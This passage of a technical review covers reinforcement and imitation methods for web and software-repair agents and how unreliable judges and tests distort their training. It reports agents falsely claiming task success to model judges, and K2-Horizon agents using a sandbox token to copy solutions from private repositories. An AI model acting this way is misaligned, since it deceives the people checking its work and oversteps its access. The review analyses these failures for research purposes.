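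Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each attempt, using a few human-labelled attempts as examples. Bai and colleagues report an average error of 2.8% against human judgement, and for almost every agent, the success rate based on Gemini's judgements was within 3 points of the human one. Similar success rates are weaker evidence of accurate judging than agreement on individual attempts, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected attempts cancel out in the total.

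DigiRL started with AutoUI, a 1.3-billion-parameter model already trained on the human demonstrations. It first trained the model on about 500 of the model's own stored attempts, then on about 1,000 new ones made during training. It used two value functions, both trained to predict the judge's verdict, to select what the model learned from.

The first value function predicts success from the instruction alone. Subtracting this prediction from the actual result ranks the attempts, with successes on difficult tasks at the top, and training keeps only the highest-ranked. (The offline stage skips this filter and uses all the successes.) The second predicts success from the current screen as well. If $V(s_t)$ is that prediction, $r$ the final verdict and $H$ the last turn, a step before the last one scores

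$$A_t = \lambda^{H-t}\,r + \big(1-\lambda^{H-t}\,r\big)\big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)$$

and training keeps it if the score exceeds $1/H$. The first term gives credit to steps near the end of a success. The second asks whether the step improved the agent's prospects. Suppose $H$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A pointless scroll eight turns before the end of a successful attempt scores about 0.004, so it is dropped. Filtered imitation would copy it. The loss on the remaining steps is the ordinary imitation loss, so DigiRL amounts to filtered imitation with a learned filter that works step by step.

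The table gives success rates on 96 test instructions from each of two subsets, with Gemini as the judge:

| Training | General tasks (%) | Web shopping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human demonstrations | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| Filtered imitation, stored attempts only | 50.7 | 45.8 |
| DigiRL, stored attempts only | 62.8 | 45.8 |
| Filtered imitation, stored then new attempts | 61.5 | 57.8 |
| DigiRL, stored then new attempts | 71.9 | 67.2 |

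Filtered imitation achieved about four-fifths of DigiRL's improvement over imitation, so most of the benefit came from practising on current websites and learning from the agent's own attempts. The imitation model suffered from covariate shift and often could not recover from a mistake. In one case it switched on voice input by accident and stayed on that page until it ran out of turns.

The remaining gap is about 10 points on each subset, or roughly two standard errors. Bai and colleagues attribute it to the two filters. In their ablations on web shopping, favouring difficult tasks made learning about 25% faster, and selecting steps improved efficiency by another 12%. Each method also collected its own new attempts, so an early lead would have given DigiRL better data to learn from. In the rows for stored attempts, which remove that advantage, DigiRL led by 12 points on general tasks but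 had no lead on shopping. This suggests that selecting steps helps on some tasks but doesn't explain the whole gap.

A trained agent also goes out of date as its environment changes. Bai and colleagues trained an agent on attempts from 1 to 3 June 2024 and tested it from 7 to 11 June. When its weights were frozen, the agent gradually got worse at shopping tasks as sites and apps changed, while a copy that kept training on new attempts maintained its performance.

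### Agent Q: preference pairs from a search tree

DigiRL uses filters so that it trains only on steps worth copying. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) also uses the bad steps, by pairing better actions with worse ones from a tree of possible actions and training on the pairs with DPO.

At each web page, the model proposes several actions, and a copy of the base model ranks them by how useful they seem. Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, then decides which to try. It favours actions with a high average reward so far but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. From the new page the agent continues to the end of the task, and the final result, 1 or 0, updates the average for every action along the way. The value of an action combines this average $\tilde Q$ with a score $\hat Q$ from the ranking:

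$$Q(h,a) = \alpha\,\tilde Q(h,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat Q(h,a)$$

Two actions on the same page become a preference pair if their values differ by more than a set threshold. Both actions follow the same history, so DPO's normaliser cancels, as it does for REFUEL and SWEET-RL.

Agent Q is "off-policy" in how it handles the reference policy. It records each action's probability when the model generates the action and looks it up during training, which saves the computation of running a frozen copy of the model. The reference for each action is therefore the version of the model that produced it, so the penalty keeps the policy close to its data rather than to one starting point. An earlier workshop version, *Agent Q* (2024), reports that DPO had been unstable in successive online rounds and that accumulating attempts in a buffer worked better.

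The researchers tested the method on WebShop and on live restaurant bookings on the OpenTable website. WebShop's own program scored the purchases. For bookings, OpenAI's GPT-4V checked the date and time, party size, user details and whether the agent had clicked to complete the reservation. The WebShop agent started from a model already trained on WebShop demonstrations, and the booking agent started from Llama-3-70B.

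| Method | WebShop success (%) | OpenTable success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| Filtered imitation | 31.3 | 67.2 |
| DPO on whole attempts | 40.6 | 71.8 |
| Agent Q, no search at test time | 41.5 | 81.7 |
| Search at test time, without Agent Q training | 48.4 | 84.3 |
| Agent Q, with search at test time | 50.5 | 95.4 |

(One figure caption in the paper gives 37.5% for whole-attempt DPO on WebShop, but the main text and the workshop version both have 40.6%.)

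On WebShop, pairs from the search tree raised the score only 0.9 points above that of whole-attempt DPO. Search at test time raised the starting model's score by 19.8 points, and Agent Q's training added only 2.1 more. The trained agents nearly always chose from the first page of results, so being able to go back and look elsewhere mattered more than choosing slightly better at each step. *Agent Q* reports that taking the best of eight attempts also beat DPO.

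Training helped more with bookings, which took 13.9 steps on average, compared with 6.8 on WebShop. Without search, Agent Q scored 14.5 points higher than the filtered-imitation model it started from and 9.9 points higher than whole-attempt DPO. The score fell to 75.2% when the preference pairs were based only on final results, without the model's ranking of actions, so the ranking accounts for most of the lead over whole-attempt DPO. With search, training raised the score from 84.3% to 95.4%.

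The 95.4% is not a fair measure of how often the agent would succeed on its first try. Putta and colleagues describe a search that completes attempts and learns from their rewards. If it works the same way at test time, the agent gets several tries at each booking, with feedback on each one. An agent that explores by submitting reservations may also leave real ones behind, and Putta and colleagues acknowledge that searching on live sites may involve many risky interactions.

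### WebRL: a trained judge and a supply of tasks

A script can generate booking requests by combining restaurants, dates and party sizes, but other websites lack such a ready supply of practice tasks. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) used WebArena, a set of self-hosted sites that includes a forum, a shop, a map and a copy of the programming platform GitLab. They had only about 1,000 training instructions, so they made the system write more.

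Training ran in eight phases. At the start of each, a language model wrote variations on tasks the agent had failed. The agent's critic estimated the agent's chance of success at each new task, and only tasks with estimates between 0.05 and 0.75 stayed in. GPT-4o then removed those that were impossible on these sites.

The new tasks had no rules for checking success, so Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge. It reads the instruction, the list of actions and the final page, and an attempt counts as a success if the judge gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO". Its training labels came from applying WebArena's checking rules to attempts at tasks that had them. The judge agreed with those rules 80.8% of the time on the test tasks and with people on 79.4% of 100 attempts. GPT-4 judges scored 71% to 73%.

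The policy update resembles REFUEL's regression. It fits $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each action to the action's estimated advantage, using the previous phase's policy as the reference. To limit forgetting, each phase also replays actions from past successes, but only those to which the current agent assigns a probability of roughly 50% to 95%. The agent learns little from actions above this range, and training on actions below it moved the policy too far.

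These are success rates on the 165 test tasks of WebArena-Lite, scored by the benchmark's rules:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | GLM-4-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Imitation | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| Filtered imitation | 23.0 | 24.8 |
| DigiRL | 30.3 | 31.5 |
| WebRL | 42.4 | 43.0 |

Filtered imitation gained little on websites, despite its large gains on phones. Qi and colleagues observed that agents trained with either imitation method repeated certain actions too often, such as scrolling down, and got stuck in loops.

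WebRL's 12-point lead over DigiRL probably comes more from its curriculum than from its update rule. DigiRL trained on a fixed set of tasks. In a test of WebRL's first phase alone, the best setting reached 31.5%, about the same as DigiRL's final score. Without new tasks in later phases, WebRL improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower score, and its performance got worse over time when replay was removed.

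### How often the judges are wrong

All these agents learned from verdicts that were sometimes wrong. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks. When two experts labelled the same attempt, they agreed on whether it had succeeded 89.3% of the time. The most precise of the 12 model judges, based on GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision (the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded) and accepted 83.1% of the successful attempts. The benchmarks' own rules had 83.8% precision but accepted only 55.9% of the successful attempts.

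The rules often rejected correct answers because of their wording. For example, when asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine, an agent that answers in a full sentence fails a rule that expects only "Acadia National Park". Model judges tended to accept the agent's claims of success. In one case, an agent was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon on the box. It only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge recorded a purchase. In another, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge agreed.

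Such errors can change a ranking. On WebArena tasks, experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL at 33.3%. Rule-based scoring put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, at 29.5% to GPT-4o's 25.6%.

The rules are still unreliable for more recent agents. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same 165 tasks under four conditions and reviewed every run that the rules had failed. In each condition, 9 to 14 of these runs had actually succeeded, and counting them raised the score by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The score in the best condition rose from 30.9% to 38.2%. The reviewers did not check for failures among the runs that the rules had passed, so the corrected scores may be slightly too high.

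Even under the corrected scoring rules, GPT-5.5 scored below the 42.4% that WebRL's 8B model achieved under the uncorrected ones. The set-ups differ, but training on these sites probably taught the small model where to find things and which answer format the rules accept, knowledge that would not help it much elsewhere.

Model judges have improved more. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,019 human-labelled attempts on the web, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. The most accurate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 91.1% of the successes and rejected 88.9% of the failures. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, accepted 99.8% of the successes but rejected only 46.3% of the failures. On 284 difficult attempts, most of which the human labellers had at first disagreed about, Claude's accuracy was 69.7%. Since 70% of those attempts were failures, a judge that rejected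 everything would have been about as accurate.

### What a wrong verdict does to each method

Take a judge slightly different from the best one in that test, which passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 200 successes and 800 failures. The judge passes 180 of the successes and 80 of the failures, so 80 of the 260 attempts in the filtered set, about 31%, are failures. The share depends heavily on how good the agent already is:

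| Agent's true success rate | Successes passed, per 1,000 attempts | Failures passed | Failures in the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |

The same judge therefore does the most harm at the start of training and on the hardest tasks. With Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge, 68% of the filtered set would be failures even if the agent's success rate were 20%. This is another reason to start with imitation and to drop tasks that the agent almost never completes, as WebRL's critic does.

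Filtered imitation trains the model to copy wrongly accepted attempts in full, but it loses only some training data when the judge wrongly rejects a success. This is why Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision. Wrongly rejected successes do more damage in DPO and online reinforcement learning, which also train on rejected attempts and so make the model less likely to repeat behaviour that worked.

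For DPO, suppose each pair consists of one accepted and one rejected attempt, drawn at random from the 20% example. About 67% of the pairs then rank a success above a failure, fewer than 1% do the reverse, and about 30% rank one failure above another. The pairs of failures would mostly add noise if the judge's errors were random. In practice, though, both attempts in a pair come from the same task. If the agent never completes that task, every pair contains two failures, and the preferred one is the attempt the judge wrongly accepted.

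GRPO can magnify such an error. When all eight attempts at a task fail, this judge still passes at least one of them 57% of the time. If it passes exactly one, GRPO gives that failed attempt an advantage of +2.65 instead of zero.

Over many attempts, random errors in an online reward are easier to tolerate. The average reward for an agent with true success rate $p$ is $0.1 + 0.8p$, which still rises with $p$. The errors make learning slower and noisier without changing which policy is best. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses this to correct the reward. If the judge passes a share $t$ of successes and $f$ of failures, its verdict $\tilde r$ becomes

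$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{t - f}$$

For the judge above, the correction counts a pass as 1.125 and a rejection as −0.125, which makes the average exactly $p$. The correction would make no difference under GRPO, however, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which undoes it.

Sun and colleagues' results contradict the assumption so far that every failure is equally likely to fool the judge. In two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task. Changing which screenshots the judges saw moved their accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and flipped 22.7% of the verdicts. A failed attempt that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore more likely to pass than one that ends with an apology. No fixed correction can remove this bias, because $f$ depends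 on what the agent writes, and training changes what it writes even without deliberate deception.

Adding more judges helps little, because they make the same mistakes. A majority vote among the top three gained about one point over the best single judge. Running the same judge twice on the same attempts also flipped 6% to 9% of its verdicts, which hardly affects a benchmark average but does affect the rewards for individual attempts.

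### Computer-use training in 2026

By 2026 the usual method had become simpler than DigiRL's or Agent Q's. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) had trained web agents online using only success or failure as the reward, and found that it was important to train them by imitation first. *OpenWebRL* (2026) uses the same two stages. It takes a 4-billion-parameter model that can read screenshots, fine-tunes it on a small set of attempts by a stronger open model, then trains it with GRPO in real browsers on the live web.

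Filtered imitation also still works, as long as the current model keeps generating new attempts. *WebGym* (2026) raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on its test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9% with an update that the paper notes is equivalent to online filtered imitation. It needed about 24,000 attempts, roughly sixteen times as many as DigiRL, so the larger number of attempts may partly compensate for the simpler method's weaker selection.

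Running that many attempts also causes problems. *WEBSERV* (2025) points out that WebAgent-R1's set-up lets several agents share one web server, which can make training unstable. If one agent empties a shopping cart that another is filling, the second may fail despite acting correctly, and even a perfect judge would give it a misleading reward.

The cost of judging also matters at this scale. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest run of 200 updates, each with 16 attempts at 16 tasks, needs 51,200 verdicts, at a cost of roughly $2,300 if GPT-5.5 is the judge and $4,000 if Claude Opus 4.8 is. They therefore trained a 9-billion-parameter judge, OS-Shepherd, which would cost about $68 for the same run. They trained it first on nearly 100,000 judgements on which several strong models had agreed, then with GRPO on failures that looked like successes. Training raised the share of failures it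 caught from 59.9% to 86.0%, but the trained judge caught only 57.6% of failures among the difficult attempts.

A good enough model judge may even train agents better than hand-written rules. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents with GRPO on desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld, changing only the source of the reward. Averaged over two models and three kinds of task, agents trained on its model judge had a success rate on test tasks 3.3 percentage points (about 2.9 standard errors) higher than agents trained on the benchmark's own rules. Agents trained on the rules scored higher on the training tasks, but those tasks were scored by the same rules. Each kind of task had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, so the result needs repeating on a larger set. One likely reason for the gain is that the judge's reward is more fine-grained, so the agent can still learn when a pass-or-fail rule would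 score every attempt the same.

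## Software repair: learning from successful runs

Many software tasks come with a test, while few tasks on the open web do. When developers fix a bug in an open-source project, they often add tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. The project's history therefore provides a task (the bug report, or issue), a starting point (the code before the fix) and a checker (the tests). SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from the history of 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers reviewed, and SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 simpler ones.

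A repository's history contains the finished patch but none of the searching, wrong guesses and test runs that led to it, so a model can't learn the job turn by turn from the patch alone. Filtered imitation generates such steps by having a strong model attempt the issues, then trains a smaller model on the runs that pass the tests. Once the runs have been collected, training is ordinary fine-tuning and needs no critic, reward model or live environment, which probably explains much of the method's popularity.

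### The SWE-Gym recipe

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a public training environment of this kind. SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, none of which appear in SWE-bench. It took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 processor-core hours to install the right dependencies for each old version of the code and confirm that the developers' patch passed more tests than the unfixed code.

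GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the attempts in OpenHands, a general-purpose agent program that gave them a terminal and a file editor. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on 491 successful runs, which averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. In the table, a run counts as stuck if the agent repeats the same action three times in a row.

| Model | Lite, before (%) | Lite, after (%) | Verified, before (%) | Verified, after (%) | Stuck on Verified, before (%) | Stuck on Verified, after (%) |
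|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 10.6 | 39.6 | 21.0 |
| 14B | 2.7 | 12.7 | 4.0 | 16.4 | 32.1 | 21.3 |
| 32B | 3.0 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 20.6 | 29.4 | 23.8 |

These are large gains from only 491 example runs, although the fine-tuned agents still got stuck in more than a fifth of their own runs. Scores were still rising when all the examples had been used. The examples covered only 294 different tasks, and Pan and colleagues say the main limit was the cost of sampling more runs.

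They also used failed runs to train a second 32B model, a verifier, which predicted from the transcript and the patch whether a run had succeeded. Its training data contained 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures. When the agent made 16 attempts at each task and the verifier chose one, success on Verified rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of tasks, so a better verifier could have added up to 11 points. The verifier worked best when its training data included the agent's own runs. With only GPT-4o's and Claude's runs, the success rate levelled off early, at around 22%.

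### What the filter does to the data

Keeping only successful runs over-represents easy tasks in the training set. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at each of two tasks and solves one 80% of the time and the other 2%. On average, the easy task contributes 24 runs and the hard one 0.6. Pan and colleagues reduced this bias in some experiments by keeping at most two successful runs per task, which in this example would cut the imbalance from 40:1 to about 3.5:1. They chose the runs with the fewest turns, which also removes some wasteful ones. Training on the capped data gave slightly better results than training on the full set and took less time. But a task the model never solves still contributes no runs.

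The bias matters most when a model learns from its own successes. Pan and colleagues tested this kind of training in MoatlessTools, a program that leads the model through fixed stages of a repair. In each of two rounds, the model made 30 attempts at each of 230 easier tasks and then trained on the successful attempts. The 7B model's score on Lite rose from 7.0% to 9.0% and then to 10.0%. The 32B model's score rose from 19.0% to 19.7%, a gain of two tasks, in the first round and did not rise in the second.

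The same method lowered performance in OpenHands, where the model has to plan the whole repair. The fine-tuned 32B model attempted every SWE-Gym task six times and succeeded in 868 of about 14,600 attempts. Pan and colleagues then trained the original model on these 868 runs together with the 491 from stronger models, and it scored 8.7% on Lite instead of 15.3%. They suggest that a stronger starting model or a method such as PPO might do better. The mixture may also be part of the problem, since nearly two-thirds of the runs came from a model that failed 94% of the time and probably succeeded mostly on the easiest tasks.

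### Keeping the good steps of failed runs

Keeping only successful runs discards all of a failed repair, which may include a sensible search and a correct reproduction of the bug as well as one bad edit. In SWE-smith, a set of about 25,000 runs on synthetic repair tasks, 61% failed. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the programming-tools company JetBrains for learning from failed runs.

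Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a critic, labels every step of a failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful, without knowing how the run ended. Each step then gets a weight in the imitation loss:

$$-\sum_i\sum_t w_t^i\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid h_t^i)$$

Training gives harmful steps in failed runs a weight of 0 and all other steps a weight of 1. Harmful steps stay in the history the model reads, so if the agent edits the wrong file at turn 6 and undoes the edit at turn 7, the model learns to undo the edit but not to make it. Labelling 5,000 failed runs cost $660.

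Slinko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 5,000 successful runs, 5,000 failed runs or both, and evaluated it on Verified:

| Training data | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Failed runs | 28.5 |
| Failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7 |
| Successful runs (filtered imitation) | 30.9 |
| Both | 28.5 |
| Both, harmful steps masked in failed runs | 32.2 |
| Both, harmful steps masked in all runs | 29.4 |

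Filtering gained 2.4 points over training on everything, and masking gained 3.7. More surprisingly, training only on failures (second row) produced about nine-tenths of the improvement that training on successes did. The model apparently learned mostly how to work as an agent, such as how to search a project, edit files and run tests. A strong model does these things competently even when its final patch is wrong. When Slinko and colleagues checked 20 runs by hand, they classed at most 24% of the steps in failed runs as mistakes.

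Masking's 1.3-point lead over filtering has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. That interval reflects repeated evaluations of the models, however, and two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. The evidence for masking is better when models train on failed runs alone. There, three models trained without masking were compared with two trained with it, and masking gained 1.1 points (interval 0.4 to 1.8). In the comparison with filtering, masking also had twice as many runs to learn from. SWE-smith contains nearly 10,000 successful runs, so an obvious test would have been to give filtering more of those. On harder tasks, though, there may be no extra successful runs to add.

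The critic was not very accurate. On 444 steps labelled by hand, it flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. The trained model therefore still copied most of the mistakes. Successful runs contain mistakes too, and the critic flagged 4.1% of their steps, compared with 7.1% in failed runs. Masking the flagged steps in successful runs as well lowered the score to 29.4%, although it should have helped. The critic's instructions may explain the drop. It was instructed to compare each step with the shortest correct path and to treat looking at irrelevant files as harmful, but an agent that doesn't know the answer has to look at some irrelevant files. The drop may also be partly chance, since the result probably comes from a single trained model.

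### When the tests are wrong

So far, success has meant passing the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways in which a wrong patch can pass. Some tests never exercise the code that the patch affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially correct. Estimates of how often this happens vary with how hard researchers look:

- *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three repair systems in which an average of 7.8% of the passing patches on Verified were wrong.
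- *UTBoost* (2025) wrote additional tests and found that 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong, but these all came from 26 Verified tasks with weak tests.
- SWE-ABS's strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%), according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).

The last figure may include some correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that the SWE-ABS researchers first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they depended on details of the developers' own patch.

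The original tests have the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One task requires a program to read Python type hints, but its tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution with any other function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

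A filter that uses such tests keeps some runs with wrong patches and discards some good ones. It may also select runs that passed because the model had already seen the fix. To pass the type-hint task, a model has to choose the name "get_annotation" by luck or have seen it in the real patch. OpenAI tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found signs of such exposure in all of them, since each could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. On one task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter the tests required. A smaller model trained on such runs may learn to write names that nothing in its context supports.

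OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would accept an incomplete fix.

Flawed tests distort absolute scores more than they distort comparisons between two versions of one model, because both versions were pre-trained on the same data and graded with the same tests. They can still distort small differences, such as the 1.3 points between masking and filtering, which amount to six or seven tasks.

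Sometimes the answers leak during training itself. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one such accident. The engineers put an access token into the agents' sandboxes to get a higher limit on requests to GitHub. At first, the token also gave access to the institute's private repositories, where agents found solutions to their tasks. A copied solution passes even a perfect set of tests, so any method that relies on test results would reinforce the copying.

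One precaution is to remove doubtful tasks before training. *WEFT* (2026) generated 5,000 tool-use tasks, each with its own checker, and had a model attempt every task 16 times. A language model also scored the attempts, and *WEFT* kept 1,954 tasks based on how consistent these scores were with the checkers'.

### Same prompts, same checker: GRPO against filtered imitation

If filtered imitation leaves out the hard tasks and the failures, reinforcement learning should have an advantage, since it uses both. Comparisons on real agent tasks rarely isolate that advantage, because the data and starting models usually differ too. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, controlled for both on a single-turn task. In each problem, the model is given a range of integers, filters and transforms them in several steps, and answers with one number, such as the median of the remaining values.

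Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with filtered imitation and with GRPO on three sets of prompts: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" set of the 73 mixed prompts that the untrained model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. For filtered imitation, the untrained model answered each prompt 192 times, and Chaudhry trained it on all the correct answers. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight fresh answers to each of eight prompts. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods therefore sampled 19,200 answers per set. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for filtered imitation on each set of prompts, but used one existing recipe for GRPO. Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses before training. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three seeds. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

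| Method | Easy prompts (%) | Mixed prompts (%) | Curated prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Filtered imitation, three rounds | – | – | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

GRPO outperformed filtered imitation by 10.9 points on the curated prompts (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.1) and by 8.4 and 9.2 points on the other two sets. Models trained with GRPO wrote longer answers, and more of their answers were cut off at the length limit and counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off answer from filtered imitation had been right and every cut-off answer from GRPO had been wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points. The reward also had to depend on correctness. In single runs on the mixed prompts, GRPO with random rewards lowered accuracy to 47.7%, and GRPO with rewards for answer format alone reached 63.7%.

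Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from the hardest third of the test problems. The untrained model solved 29.0% of these, models trained by filtered imitation solved 23.3% to 29.7%, and models trained by GRPO solved 40.7% to 58.0%. Filtered imitation may have done worse because few of its training examples came from hard prompts. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that the filter kept. GRPO, by contrast, draws the same number of answers for every prompt it visits, and if only one of eight succeeds, that answer gets an especially large advantage.

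Training filtered imitation only on prompts with mixed results gave a slightly lower score than training it on the uncurated prompts. Chaudhry had predicted that this curation would recover most of the gap, because GRPO in effect ignores all other prompts. Sampling new answers from the improving model helped more. Three rounds of filtering gained 3.2 points over one round, about 30% of the gap, though re-evaluating a model on a different machine could move its score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points could come from learning from wrong answers, refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate or the larger number of answers on this set. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

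GRPO made the model more reliable without extending what it could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98.0% at least once, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. The starting figure of 98% left little room to improve, and agents that act over many turns may behave differently.

Three earlier studies that Chaudhry cites suggest a smaller difference between the two methods. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on correct answers was competitive with GRPO and PPO, and attributed most of GRPO's advantage to discarding prompts for which every answer is wrong. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argued that, under the usual assumptions, GRPO amounts to repeated, filtered supervised fine-tuning, and matched GRPO's performance with a version of that fine-tuning that used both right and wrong answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness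 of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that penalising wrong answers alone often did as well as GRPO, while reinforcing right answers alone improved the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts.

These results are compatible with Chaudhry's. The filtered methods in the first two studies drew new samples from the current model at every iteration, and the first study chose its prompts from about 860,000 problems. Chaudhry's version sampled only once, from at most 100 prompts. It barely improved on the untrained model, so it trailed GRPO by roughly GRPO's entire gain. It also didn't limit the number of answers per prompt, though Pan and colleagues had found such a limit useful. Filtered imitation apparently gets closer to GRPO's results as it adopts more of GRPO's features, particularly fresh samples.

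Many software agents, like Chaudhry's model, train on a fixed set of runs, but the agents' runs come from a stronger model. A small model can learn from them to do things it would almost never do by itself, which was not possible with either method in Chaudhry's experiment. The 10.9 points are therefore a poor estimate of how much reinforcement learning would improve a repair agent.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and practice

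Developers often use imitation first and reinforcement learning second, and must decide how to divide their budget between them. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a budget of 1,000 units, with each demonstration using ten units and each practice attempt one. The model trained only on games with two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution. The larger test games had four rooms, six objects and an eight-step solution.

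| Demonstrations | Practice attempts (PPO) | Small games, imitation only (%) | Small games, after PPO (%) | Larger games, imitation only (%) | Larger games, after PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 54 | – | 11 |
| 20 | 800 | 59 | 62 | 15 | 15 |
| 40 | 600 | 75 | 72 | 51 | 44 |
| 60 | 400 | 71 | 85 | 53 | 59 |
| 80 | 200 | 94 | 95 | 29 | 35 |
| 100 | 0 | 95 | – | 55 | – |

Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend combining 60 demonstrations with 400 attempts, because this mix scored best on the larger games, and they conclude that reinforcement learning is essential for generalising. The table only weakly supports that claim. The recommended mix beat pure imitation by 4 points on the larger games but lost to it by 10 on the small ones. The scores also vary erratically with the number of demonstrations. Increasing it from 60 to 80 cut the imitation model's score on the larger games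 from 53% to 29%, and increasing it to 100 brought the score back up to 55%. In a separate run, 5,000 practice attempts without any demonstrations reached 88% on the small games but only 12% on the larger ones. In this experiment, demonstrations seem to have helped generalisation more than practice did.

The demonstrations have to suit the task. Wang and Ammanabrolu found that PPO training on TextWorld quickly collapsed when it started from a model that had imitated household tasks in ALFWorld. The same happened when they swapped the two environments.

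On software repair, how success is scored mattered more. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 90 SWE-Gym tasks and tested it on 25 others:

| Reward during training | Test result (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 4.0 |
| 1 if all the tests pass, otherwise 0 | 4.2 |
| Share of the tests passed | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge, using tests it wrote itself | 9.3 |
| A smaller model, CodeRM-8B, as judge in the same way | 7.2 |

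The model learned almost nothing from the pass-or-fail reward, probably because it so rarely passed every test that most groups of attempts contained only failures. With partial credit, attempts within such a group can receive different rewards. However, the comparison favours partial credit because the evaluation is also based on the share of tests passed, and an agent that passes 22% of the tests has not necessarily fixed 22% of the bugs. Partial credit could also reward an agent for passing the easy tests and ignoring the bug. The limit on tool calls mattered too. Training brought no improvement with a limit of 10 calls, while a limit of 40 gave the 22% result.

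### When practice alone is enough

It is easier to reward an agent for finding the right code than for fixing it. In *CODESCOUT*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained agents to read an issue, search the project with ordinary terminal commands and name the files, modules and functions that need changing. The correct locations come from the developers' patch. The reward is the sum of three F1 scores, one each for files, modules and functions, which balance naming the right places against naming too many. An agent that finds the file but not the function therefore still gets partial credit. Each attempt takes little compute because the project's code never has to run, and agents had only four to six turns.

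Scores on Verified are F1 out of 100, first for files and then for functions:

| Starting model | Untrained | After filtered imitation | After reinforcement learning |
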